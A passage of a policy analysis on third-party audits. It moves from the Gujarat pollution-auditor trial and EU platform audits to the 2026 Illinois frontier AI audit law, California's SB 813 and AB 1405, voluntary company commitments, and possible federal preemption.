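Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The trial covered 473 plants in and around the state's two largest cities during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

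| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, $900 per audit in the first year |
| Rechecks of readings | None that the auditors expected | A random 20 percent |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

Engineering colleges did the rechecks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges could never audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing with the audit firms they checked. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

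Near the end of the trial, the researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For particles in smoke, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the rechecks found that only 41 percent were. Auditors had reported 73 percent of the readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19 percent of the rechecked readings were in that range. Across all the pollutants, audits overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

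The reform cut this false reporting by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement came at least partly from firms changing their behavior once plants could no longer choose or pay them, and not only from the reform attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

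Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own measurements and found that it had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten.

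The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings an auditor business even when someone rechecks the readings, and a plant can pay even a randomly assigned auditor to lie if nobody rechecks them. They also caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

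### Did the mandates create markets?

In Europe, auditors appeared quickly. Nineteen services became subject to the Digital Services Act's audit duty in 2023, and all had published reports by the end of 2024. The market was small, with fewer clients than services because companies such as Google and Meta own several. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that the act laid the foundations for an algorithmic auditing industry. So far, most of the work has gone to existing accounting firms.

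The European experience weakens the argument for giving auditors four years to prepare, at least for compliance audits. It also suggests that large accounting firms may accept this work even when there are few clients. But the firms could start quickly partly because they treated the audits as familiar work, checking documents and procedures. Even with a deadline, it may take longer to find people who can judge an algorithm.

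New York City's law also created business for auditors, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge. Demand was lower than the number of employers in the city would suggest. Employers that thought the law did not apply to them had no reason to buy an audit, and those using the same software could share data or even post the same report. The 18 employers in the study had only 13 different audits among them.

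Some of that business went to software. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a tool that Eticas, an audit company, built to automate compliance with the law. Software suits an audit that consists largely of calculating set ratios, but it cannot settle how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists these as questions the city left to auditors.

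Gujarat had plenty of auditors, and 42 firms took part in the trial's first year. When the researchers offered a fee that covered the work, more firms volunteered than the trial needed. The old system had also created a market, but auditors in it mostly sold cheap reports that would satisfy the regulator, a problem that counting auditors would not have revealed.

California is about to try a more gradual approach in cybersecurity. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules require audits from businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant security risk. Companies with annual revenue above $100 million must finish their first audit by April 1, 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by April 2029, and smaller ones by April 2030. This schedule gives smaller companies, which usually have fewer security staff, more time to prepare. It also spreads out demand, so auditors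 can learn from the largest clients before thousands of others need audits. Companies may use internal auditors under certain conditions, which makes the audits easier to staff but somewhat less independent.

No deadline under the California rules has passed, so they provide no evidence yet about whether staging works. Staging by revenue would not help much with frontier audits anyway, because all the covered developers are very large companies and there are no smaller companies to give later deadlines. A state could instead stage the depth of the audits, starting with records and interviews and adding repeated tests later.

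### Applying the lessons to frontier developers

An auditor can check a clear commitment in a frontier developer's safety framework, such as a promise that two managers will approve every transfer of model weights, much as European auditors checked whether platforms had kept their documents. If the framework promises only "thorough testing", the European audits suggest that an auditor will often accept the company's own definition. The European record is therefore better for compliance audits than for adequacy reviews. Even for compliance audits, a state agency could define terms such as "substantial" compliance before the first audits and require auditors to explain their own judgments. Otherwise, the company's contract with its auditor may define those terms, as Meta's did.

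New York City's problem of null compliance should be easier to avoid with frontier AI laws, because they cover only a few developers. Their computing threshold also leaves less room for argument than New York City's rule, which depends on how much weight a manager gives to a score. If the state published a list of covered companies, anyone could notice a missing audit. The auditor could also send its report directly to the state, so that a developer could not withhold a bad one.

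Assigning auditors independently is harder with so few companies. Gujarat's researchers had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while a state might have eight developers and four qualified auditors. Each audit might then have only one or two suitable candidates, and changing auditors every year would lose what they had learned about a company's systems. A state could still get the main benefit without a lottery by choosing the auditor and setting the fee, because a developer could not then replace an auditor that criticized it, as X did. That protection matters more when an auditor has only one or two clients to lose. A ban on fees that depend on the result, such as the one in Illinois, would not have prevented X's switch.

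Accrediting auditors is a weaker substitute. Gujarat certified its auditors and limited how long they could work for one plant, but the auditors still filed false reports. New York's 2026 proposal would accredit verifiers but let developers choose among them, so the reliability of the audits would depend heavily on whether the state also checked the verifiers' work.

A second team could recheck a random fifth of the controls at eight developers in 240 working days, slightly more than one full-time person works in a year. This uses the earlier estimate of 50 controls per developer and three days per control. Rechecking old approvals and test logs may be easier than remeasuring smoke, because the records do not change if the company preserves them properly. Rerunning a test on a model would take longer and require access to the version originally tested.

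Large accounting firms also have more to lose from inventing a result than a small pollution auditor does. The European reports suggest a different danger, that a firm will protect itself by limiting what it examines or declining to reach a conclusion. Rechecks should therefore cover the questions an auditor left out as well as the answers it gave.

Audits depend on a regulator that reads the reports and acts on them. Gujarat's factories cut pollution because the regulator was willing to punish them, while New York City's employers faced little risk of punishment. For frontier developers, the state would need staff who can understand a full audit report and follow up on its findings. The law should also specify whether an auditor may withhold an opinion during a government investigation. Without such a rule, an incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in could lead to an investigation,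 and the auditor could then leave the failed safeguards out of the audit because of it.

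## Why did Illinois require audits in 2026 while California kept them voluntary?

The Illinois bill's sponsors kept its audit requirement, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor Pritzker wanted to sign it. California also enacted two laws on AI audits in 2026, but they regulate auditors and let developers decide whether to hire one.

### What an Illinois auditor must check

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

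The auditor checks compliance with all of section 10. Besides following its safety framework, the developer must do the following:

- review the framework every year, and publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change;
- publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
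- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework;
- redact its published documents only for the reasons the law allows.

New York's 2026 bill to restore audits would explicitly require verifiers to check redactions and public statements. Illinois covers both only because they appear in the section that auditors check, so a hurried auditor might not compare an executive's interviews with the company's records.

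The audit does not cover incident reporting, whistleblower protection or the company's disclosure statement, which are in other sections. If a developer failed to tell the state about a death caused by loss of control of a model, the auditor would not have to mention it. But the framework must describe how the company responds to such incidents, so the auditor could still find that staff had ignored the company's own plan.

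Auditors do not have to judge whether a framework is good enough. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, told Capitol News Illinois that a developer could do everything in its framework and still have a model that is "a risky thing to have out in the world." He called the law a huge step forward and said the next step would be for outsiders to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

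Illinois also left out the deleted SB 53 clause's requirement that auditors report any part of a framework that was too unclear to check. An Illinois auditor may recommend improvements to a company's compliance processes, but if the framework promises only "thorough testing", the auditor could accept almost any test.

### Who can be an auditor, and what they can see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could meet this test by working with an evaluator such as METR. The developer picks the auditor without needing anyone's approval, and the state has no list of qualified firms. If the firm turned out to be incompetent, the Attorney General could argue that its work was not the audit the law requires, but only after the audit was over.

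The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other but does not define the term. Owning shares clearly counts, but a consulting contract worth ten times the audit fee might not, even though it could give the auditor a strong reason to keep the developer happy.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The act does not mention staff interviews or access to the models. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of files to protect its secrets. These restrictions are sensible for information about how to steal model weights, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare a year of test logs with a year of releases, or to show another auditor how they reached a conclusion. Extreme restrictions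 would probably violate the access rule, though the auditor has no quick way to challenge them.

The developer may also impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have barred contracts that stopped certain outside firms from warning the Attorney General. Illinois has no such ban for auditors. State whistleblower law protects audit team members from retaliation by the audit firm, but it does not clearly stop the developer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against that firm.

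### Who gets the report

The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10, explain any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the audit team, disclose conflicts of interest, and explain the auditor's methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. The explanation of methods and information partly makes up for the lack of an assurance level, because readers can see whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents.

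Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law. Under the statute, officials receive only the redacted copy, even on request, although National Law Review (2026) writes that the state receives full reports. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

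The Attorney General could presumably obtain the full report through an investigation or lawsuit. The act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected the state to obtain some. But officials may have to decide whether to investigate before seeing the most important finding. The developer must explain each redaction as far as it safely can, and the following year's auditor can check whether the redactions were lawful.

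Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers violate the act if they fail to have an audit or to follow the framework, so an honest audit report could give the state much of the evidence for a case. The maximum first penalty is roughly what a reasonably thorough audit might cost, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. A developer that skipped a second audit would risk three times as much. The act sets no penalties for auditors.

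Two other provisions should make the audit requirement easier to enforce than the one in New York City's law on hiring tools. The state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can check whether a listed developer's audit report is missing. Those developers must also pay the cost of administering the law, and that money could fund staff who understand the reports.

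### Which duties start in 2027?

Published accounts differ on when the Illinois law's requirements take effect. Under Section 99, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, except where another section gives a later date. Only the framework and audit provisions delay a developer's duties, until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same dates, with the whistleblower and disclosure duties starting in 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also matches the statute, saying that the law takes effect in 2027 but phases in some obligations a year later. By contrast, WTOP's article puts the whole law in 2028, and National Law Review gives 2028 for incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

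| Duty | Starts |
|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fees | January 1, 2027 |
| Transparency reports on new models | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | January 1, 2027 |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | January 1, 2027 |
| Reporting of critical safety incidents | January 1, 2027 |
| Whistleblower protections | January 1, 2027 |
| Publishing and following a framework | January 1, 2028 |
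| Annual audit | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |

In 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency reports to summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, but it does not require a framework until 2028. This gap should matter little, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

The audit and framework duties begin on the same day. The act does not specify what period the first audit must cover or when the auditor must finish, so a developer could hire its auditor in December 2028 and publish the first report well into 2029.

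### How it compares with the earlier audit proposals

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 clause (July 2025) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with safety duties, including "reasonable care" | Substantial compliance with the framework, and the framework's clarity | Substantial compliance with the framework and disclosure duties |
| What the state gets | A redacted report, and the full one on request | A high-level summary | A redacted report |
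| What the public gets | A redacted report | Combined findings without company names | A summary and a redacted report |
| Penalty for a first skipped audit | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $100,000, or more if it created a serious risk | Up to $1 million |
| Penalties for auditors | Yes | Yes | None |

Illinois combined the easier audit question from SB 53 with most of the public disclosure from SB 1047. Customers, investors and rival companies will be able to read about each developer by name, which the SB 53 clause would not have allowed.

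The audit report will also be useful outside Illinois. A developer's framework covers its frontier models wherever people use them, so Californians can learn from the same report whether the company kept its promises in their state.

### How the Illinois bill passed

Audits had appeared in another bill from the same session, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, which combined rules for frontier developers with child-protection rules for chatbots. SB 315 dealt only with frontier AI. Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented it to a Senate committee on May 13, 2026, and on May 19 filed an amendment containing a full text of the act (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

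At a committee hearing the next day, TechNet, a trade association that had also opposed SB 53, objected to the audit. Its representative Ninia Linero said Illinois would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

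"Subjective" would have described SB 1047's audit better than the Illinois one, because an Illinois auditor mostly compares a developer's promises with its records. Two auditors might still disagree about whether a developer "substantially" complied or whether a deviation was "material". Linero was right that standards were missing, and the Illinois act doesn't assign any agency to write them.

Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, answered a different objection, that too few firms could do the audits. He had talked to House legal staff, and a working group of legislators had researched the market. Didech said they found a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms able to do the work, and so were "comfortable keeping it in the bill". He gave no count of firms or staff in the remarks CBS published. His conclusion is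 consistent with the earlier staffing estimate for a yearly compliance audit.

Amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, what audits must cover and how confidential information would be protected. CBS attributes these changes to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, Secure AI and the state emergency agency. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act. TechNet still opposed the audit requirement, but the bill's supporters did not need to drop the requirement to win votes. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, with only Republicans opposed, and the House passed it 110 to 0 the following week.

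Pritzker's attitude was also very different from Newsom's in 2025. On the day of the House vote, he posted that he looked forward to signing the bill. Legislators therefore had no reason to weaken it to avoid a veto, as California's probably did with SB 53. He signed it even though, according to Levi and colleagues, the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers. At the signing, he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar.

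The sponsors could also present the bill as mostly familiar, because it was modeled on California and New York laws that the same companies already had to prepare for. An audit requirement is easier to defend as an addition to existing duties than as part of an entirely new system. Legislators estimated that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, though they have only about 20 percent of the population.

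### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic support it?

A year earlier, both companies had been less supportive of audits, or of state regulation in general. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill after legislators removed the audit requirement, and argued that its disclosure rules put "trust but verify" into practice.

Anthropic said it supported the Illinois bill because models were becoming more powerful. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, said that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever" and that he hoped other states and the federal government would build on the law. The year before, Anthropic had treated disclosure as enough.

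OpenAI's explanation for supporting the Illinois bill was uniformity. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could advance "aligned frameworks" and so set a national direction. Uniformity is a good reason to support a copy of California's law, but it does not explain why OpenAI accepted an audit that neither California nor New York requires.

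OpenAI came closer to an explanation in September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information (MLex (2026)). He thought California could help write those rules until Congress acted. OpenAI had apparently accepted that outside assessments should be compulsory, and was arguing mainly about who should set the rules.

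The companies may also have had commercial reasons. A yearly audit costs them little compared with their revenue, and a mandate makes their large competitors pay for one too. Anthropic also helped shape the bill's details by supporting it. These motives are plausible, but neither company has publicly cited them.

The July break-in at Hugging Face cannot explain Illinois's decision to require audits, because legislators there had already voted in May. California's legislature finished its work after the break-in, when public concern about AI agents was higher, and still kept audits voluntary.

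### California's SB 813

The first version of SB 813 offered developers some legal protection if they had their AI models certified. The Attorney General would have designated private organizations to certify models, and those organizations could have withdrawn a certificate from a model that no longer met their requirements (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). If someone sued over injuries caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

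That presumption was the main incentive to volunteer, and legislators later removed it. They also dropped a plan for a new state commission on AI safety. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version covered both checks of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Those assessments would have been closer to an adequacy review.

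The law that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, requires the Government Operations Agency to decide by January 1, 2028, how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization and when to suspend or remove one. The agency must consider whether an organization can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. The organization may accept market-rate fees from the companies it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. It must also reach its conclusions free of their control (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text).

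The agency will convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, then report their findings to the legislature. These groups could help answer the objection TechNet raised in Illinois by working out what evidence an auditor needs and what counts as a serious violation.

A designated organization must send the state a yearly report on its own standards, methods, governance and funding. The law does not require the organization to report what it found at any developer, or the developer to publish its assessment. A developer could therefore keep an unfavorable assessment private.

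### What an assessment is worth in court

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes a developer's audit under one of the state's identified standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer could show the court that an outside organization had audited the model's safeguards a month earlier. A jury could treat the audit as evidence of care and still decide that the developer should have fixed an obvious weakness.

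This protects the developer much less than the presumption in the first version, which would have made the hospital prove that the developer had been careless despite its certificate. It gives injured people a fairer chance if the auditor was lenient. But it makes a voluntary assessment less attractive, because the hospital's lawyers might obtain the audit report and use its criticisms against the developer. A company that expects a bad report therefore has a reason not to commission one.

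SB 813 gives no guidance on which assessments a court should trust more. A month of testing and a year of inspection could both count as "relevant", leaving lawyers to explain the difference to the court.

### AB 1405's register of auditors

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the other law, AB 1405. She chaired the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection when it proposed SB 53's audit. AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 uses the same term and defines it as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a covered AI audit would probably include a check of compliance with SB 53.

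A registered auditor must give the client a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The auditor may not work on an audit while seeking a job with the client, or take an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The rule on relationships is broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests because it could cover a valuable consulting contract. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

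Legislators weakened the rules on auditors moving between jobs with their clients and jobs auditing them. They removed a 12-month wait before an auditor could work for a client, and a ban on auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final law bars job negotiations only during the audit, although a recent job with the client could still violate the general independence rule.

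Licensed accountants and their firms are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions. The state's Board of Accountancy would investigate complaints about them. This arrangement spares accountants from following two sets of professional rules, but the board will need to learn enough about AI to recognize a bad audit.

Registration allows an auditor to do the work but doesn't measure how well it does it. SB 813's designation is closer to a test of ability, but an auditor can legally work without it. The two laws are most useful together, since a developer could choose a registered auditor that is also designated.

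### Should supply or demand come first?

The best argument for California's approach is that an early mandate can entrench bad auditing practices. If developers must buy audits before anyone has agreed on methods, auditors may settle on the cheapest method that satisfies the law, as pollution auditors did in Gujarat. Writing the standards first gives the state a way to reject poor work from the start. It also lets auditors and developers solve security and access problems before they face a legal deadline.

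Some businesses thought even California was moving too quickly. David London of the Business Software Alliance told MLex that AI standards were still being developed nationally and internationally, and that California should build on that work instead of creating a separate system. SB 813 partly meets this objection by requiring the agency to consider existing standards, align its criteria with them as far as practicable, and try to let companies reuse audits they bought for similar purposes. A developer might therefore use its Illinois audit as part of a California assessment.

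Voluntary audits give audit firms little reason to prepare. If only two of about eight covered developers bought an assessment, the market would be a quarter of its size under a mandate. The developers with the best safety practices would also be the most likely to volunteer, while those with the most to hide could decline. Europe's mandate for platform audits, by contrast, attracted auditors quickly.

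Customers and insurers could create demand for assessments without a mandate. A bank might refuse to use a model that no designated organization had assessed, and an insurer might charge a developer less for coverage if its model had been assessed. But SB 813 does not require them to do either.

Illinois may create much of the demand for auditors that California's laws do not. Large developers covered by the Illinois law will all need auditors in 2028, and some may prefer firms that California has designated. But California's agency has until January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, to publish its criteria, and its register may not open for another year. These developers may therefore have to choose their first auditors before they know which firms California considers qualified.

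California's decision is harder to explain than Illinois's. The most likely explanation is that California's 2026 bills had a different purpose from the start, and that nobody with enough influence made their support conditional on a mandatory audit. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* identifies the sponsor of SB 813 as Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, and the bill had made participation voluntary from its first version. To require audits, California legislators would have had to replace an incentive with an obligation, only a year after they had removed an obligation from SB 53. Newsom was also asking Congress for national rules at the time. Developers' opposition does not seem to be the reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as well as the Illinois audit.

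### Voluntary promises in September 2026

Three days after Newsom signed California's laws, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

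Embedded evaluators could see much more than a yearly auditor. An evaluator who is at the company when managers decide to skip a test can object before the release, while an Illinois auditor might learn about it nine months later. But the company can change the evaluators' access or send them away unless a contract prevents it. A company's promise to invite evaluators also does not create a public report like the one Illinois requires.

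On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord shows that the largest developers were willing to accept an outside auditor in principle, even under an administration that opposed state regulation. It adds little for a company already required to get an Illinois audit, but it could bring forward the first audits if signatories hire auditors before 2028. The value of those audits would depend on what the companies let their auditors see and publish. No state official could penalize a company merely for breaking the accord.

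### Could Congress replace the state audits?

The most direct threat to the Illinois audit requirement is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require frontier developers to have independent audits and, according to National Law Review, aims to set a uniform national standard.

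The federal bill would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" concerning frontier transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting, according to MLex. Illinois could then lose its audit requirement even if the federal one were weaker. If the federal audit were at least as thorough, the public would lose little, and developers would not have to prepare for several different audits. The bill had not advanced by September 10.

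Illinois also planned for federal rules that leave state law in place. Section 17 of its act lets the state accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of compliance with its own rules, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law that required only incident reporting would not qualify, and the White House accord probably would not either, because it is not legally binding.

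The drafting of section 17 could cause trouble because it calls for federal audits of a developer's "critical safety incident reporting" that are as strict as those under the Illinois act, which does not require auditors to check incident reporting. The state agency might treat any federal audit of incident reporting as sufficient, or legislators might fix the mismatch by adding incident reports to the Illinois audit.

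MLex reported that the Trump administration promised a voluntary assessment system in a June executive order, and that critics objected when the administration kept the details private. A voluntary federal system would not by itself override the Illinois requirement.

Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programs on auditing and independent verification. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expected more states to follow California in 2027, which she called "the year of the AI audit". New York's pending bill to require annual audits is still the closest to the Illinois model.
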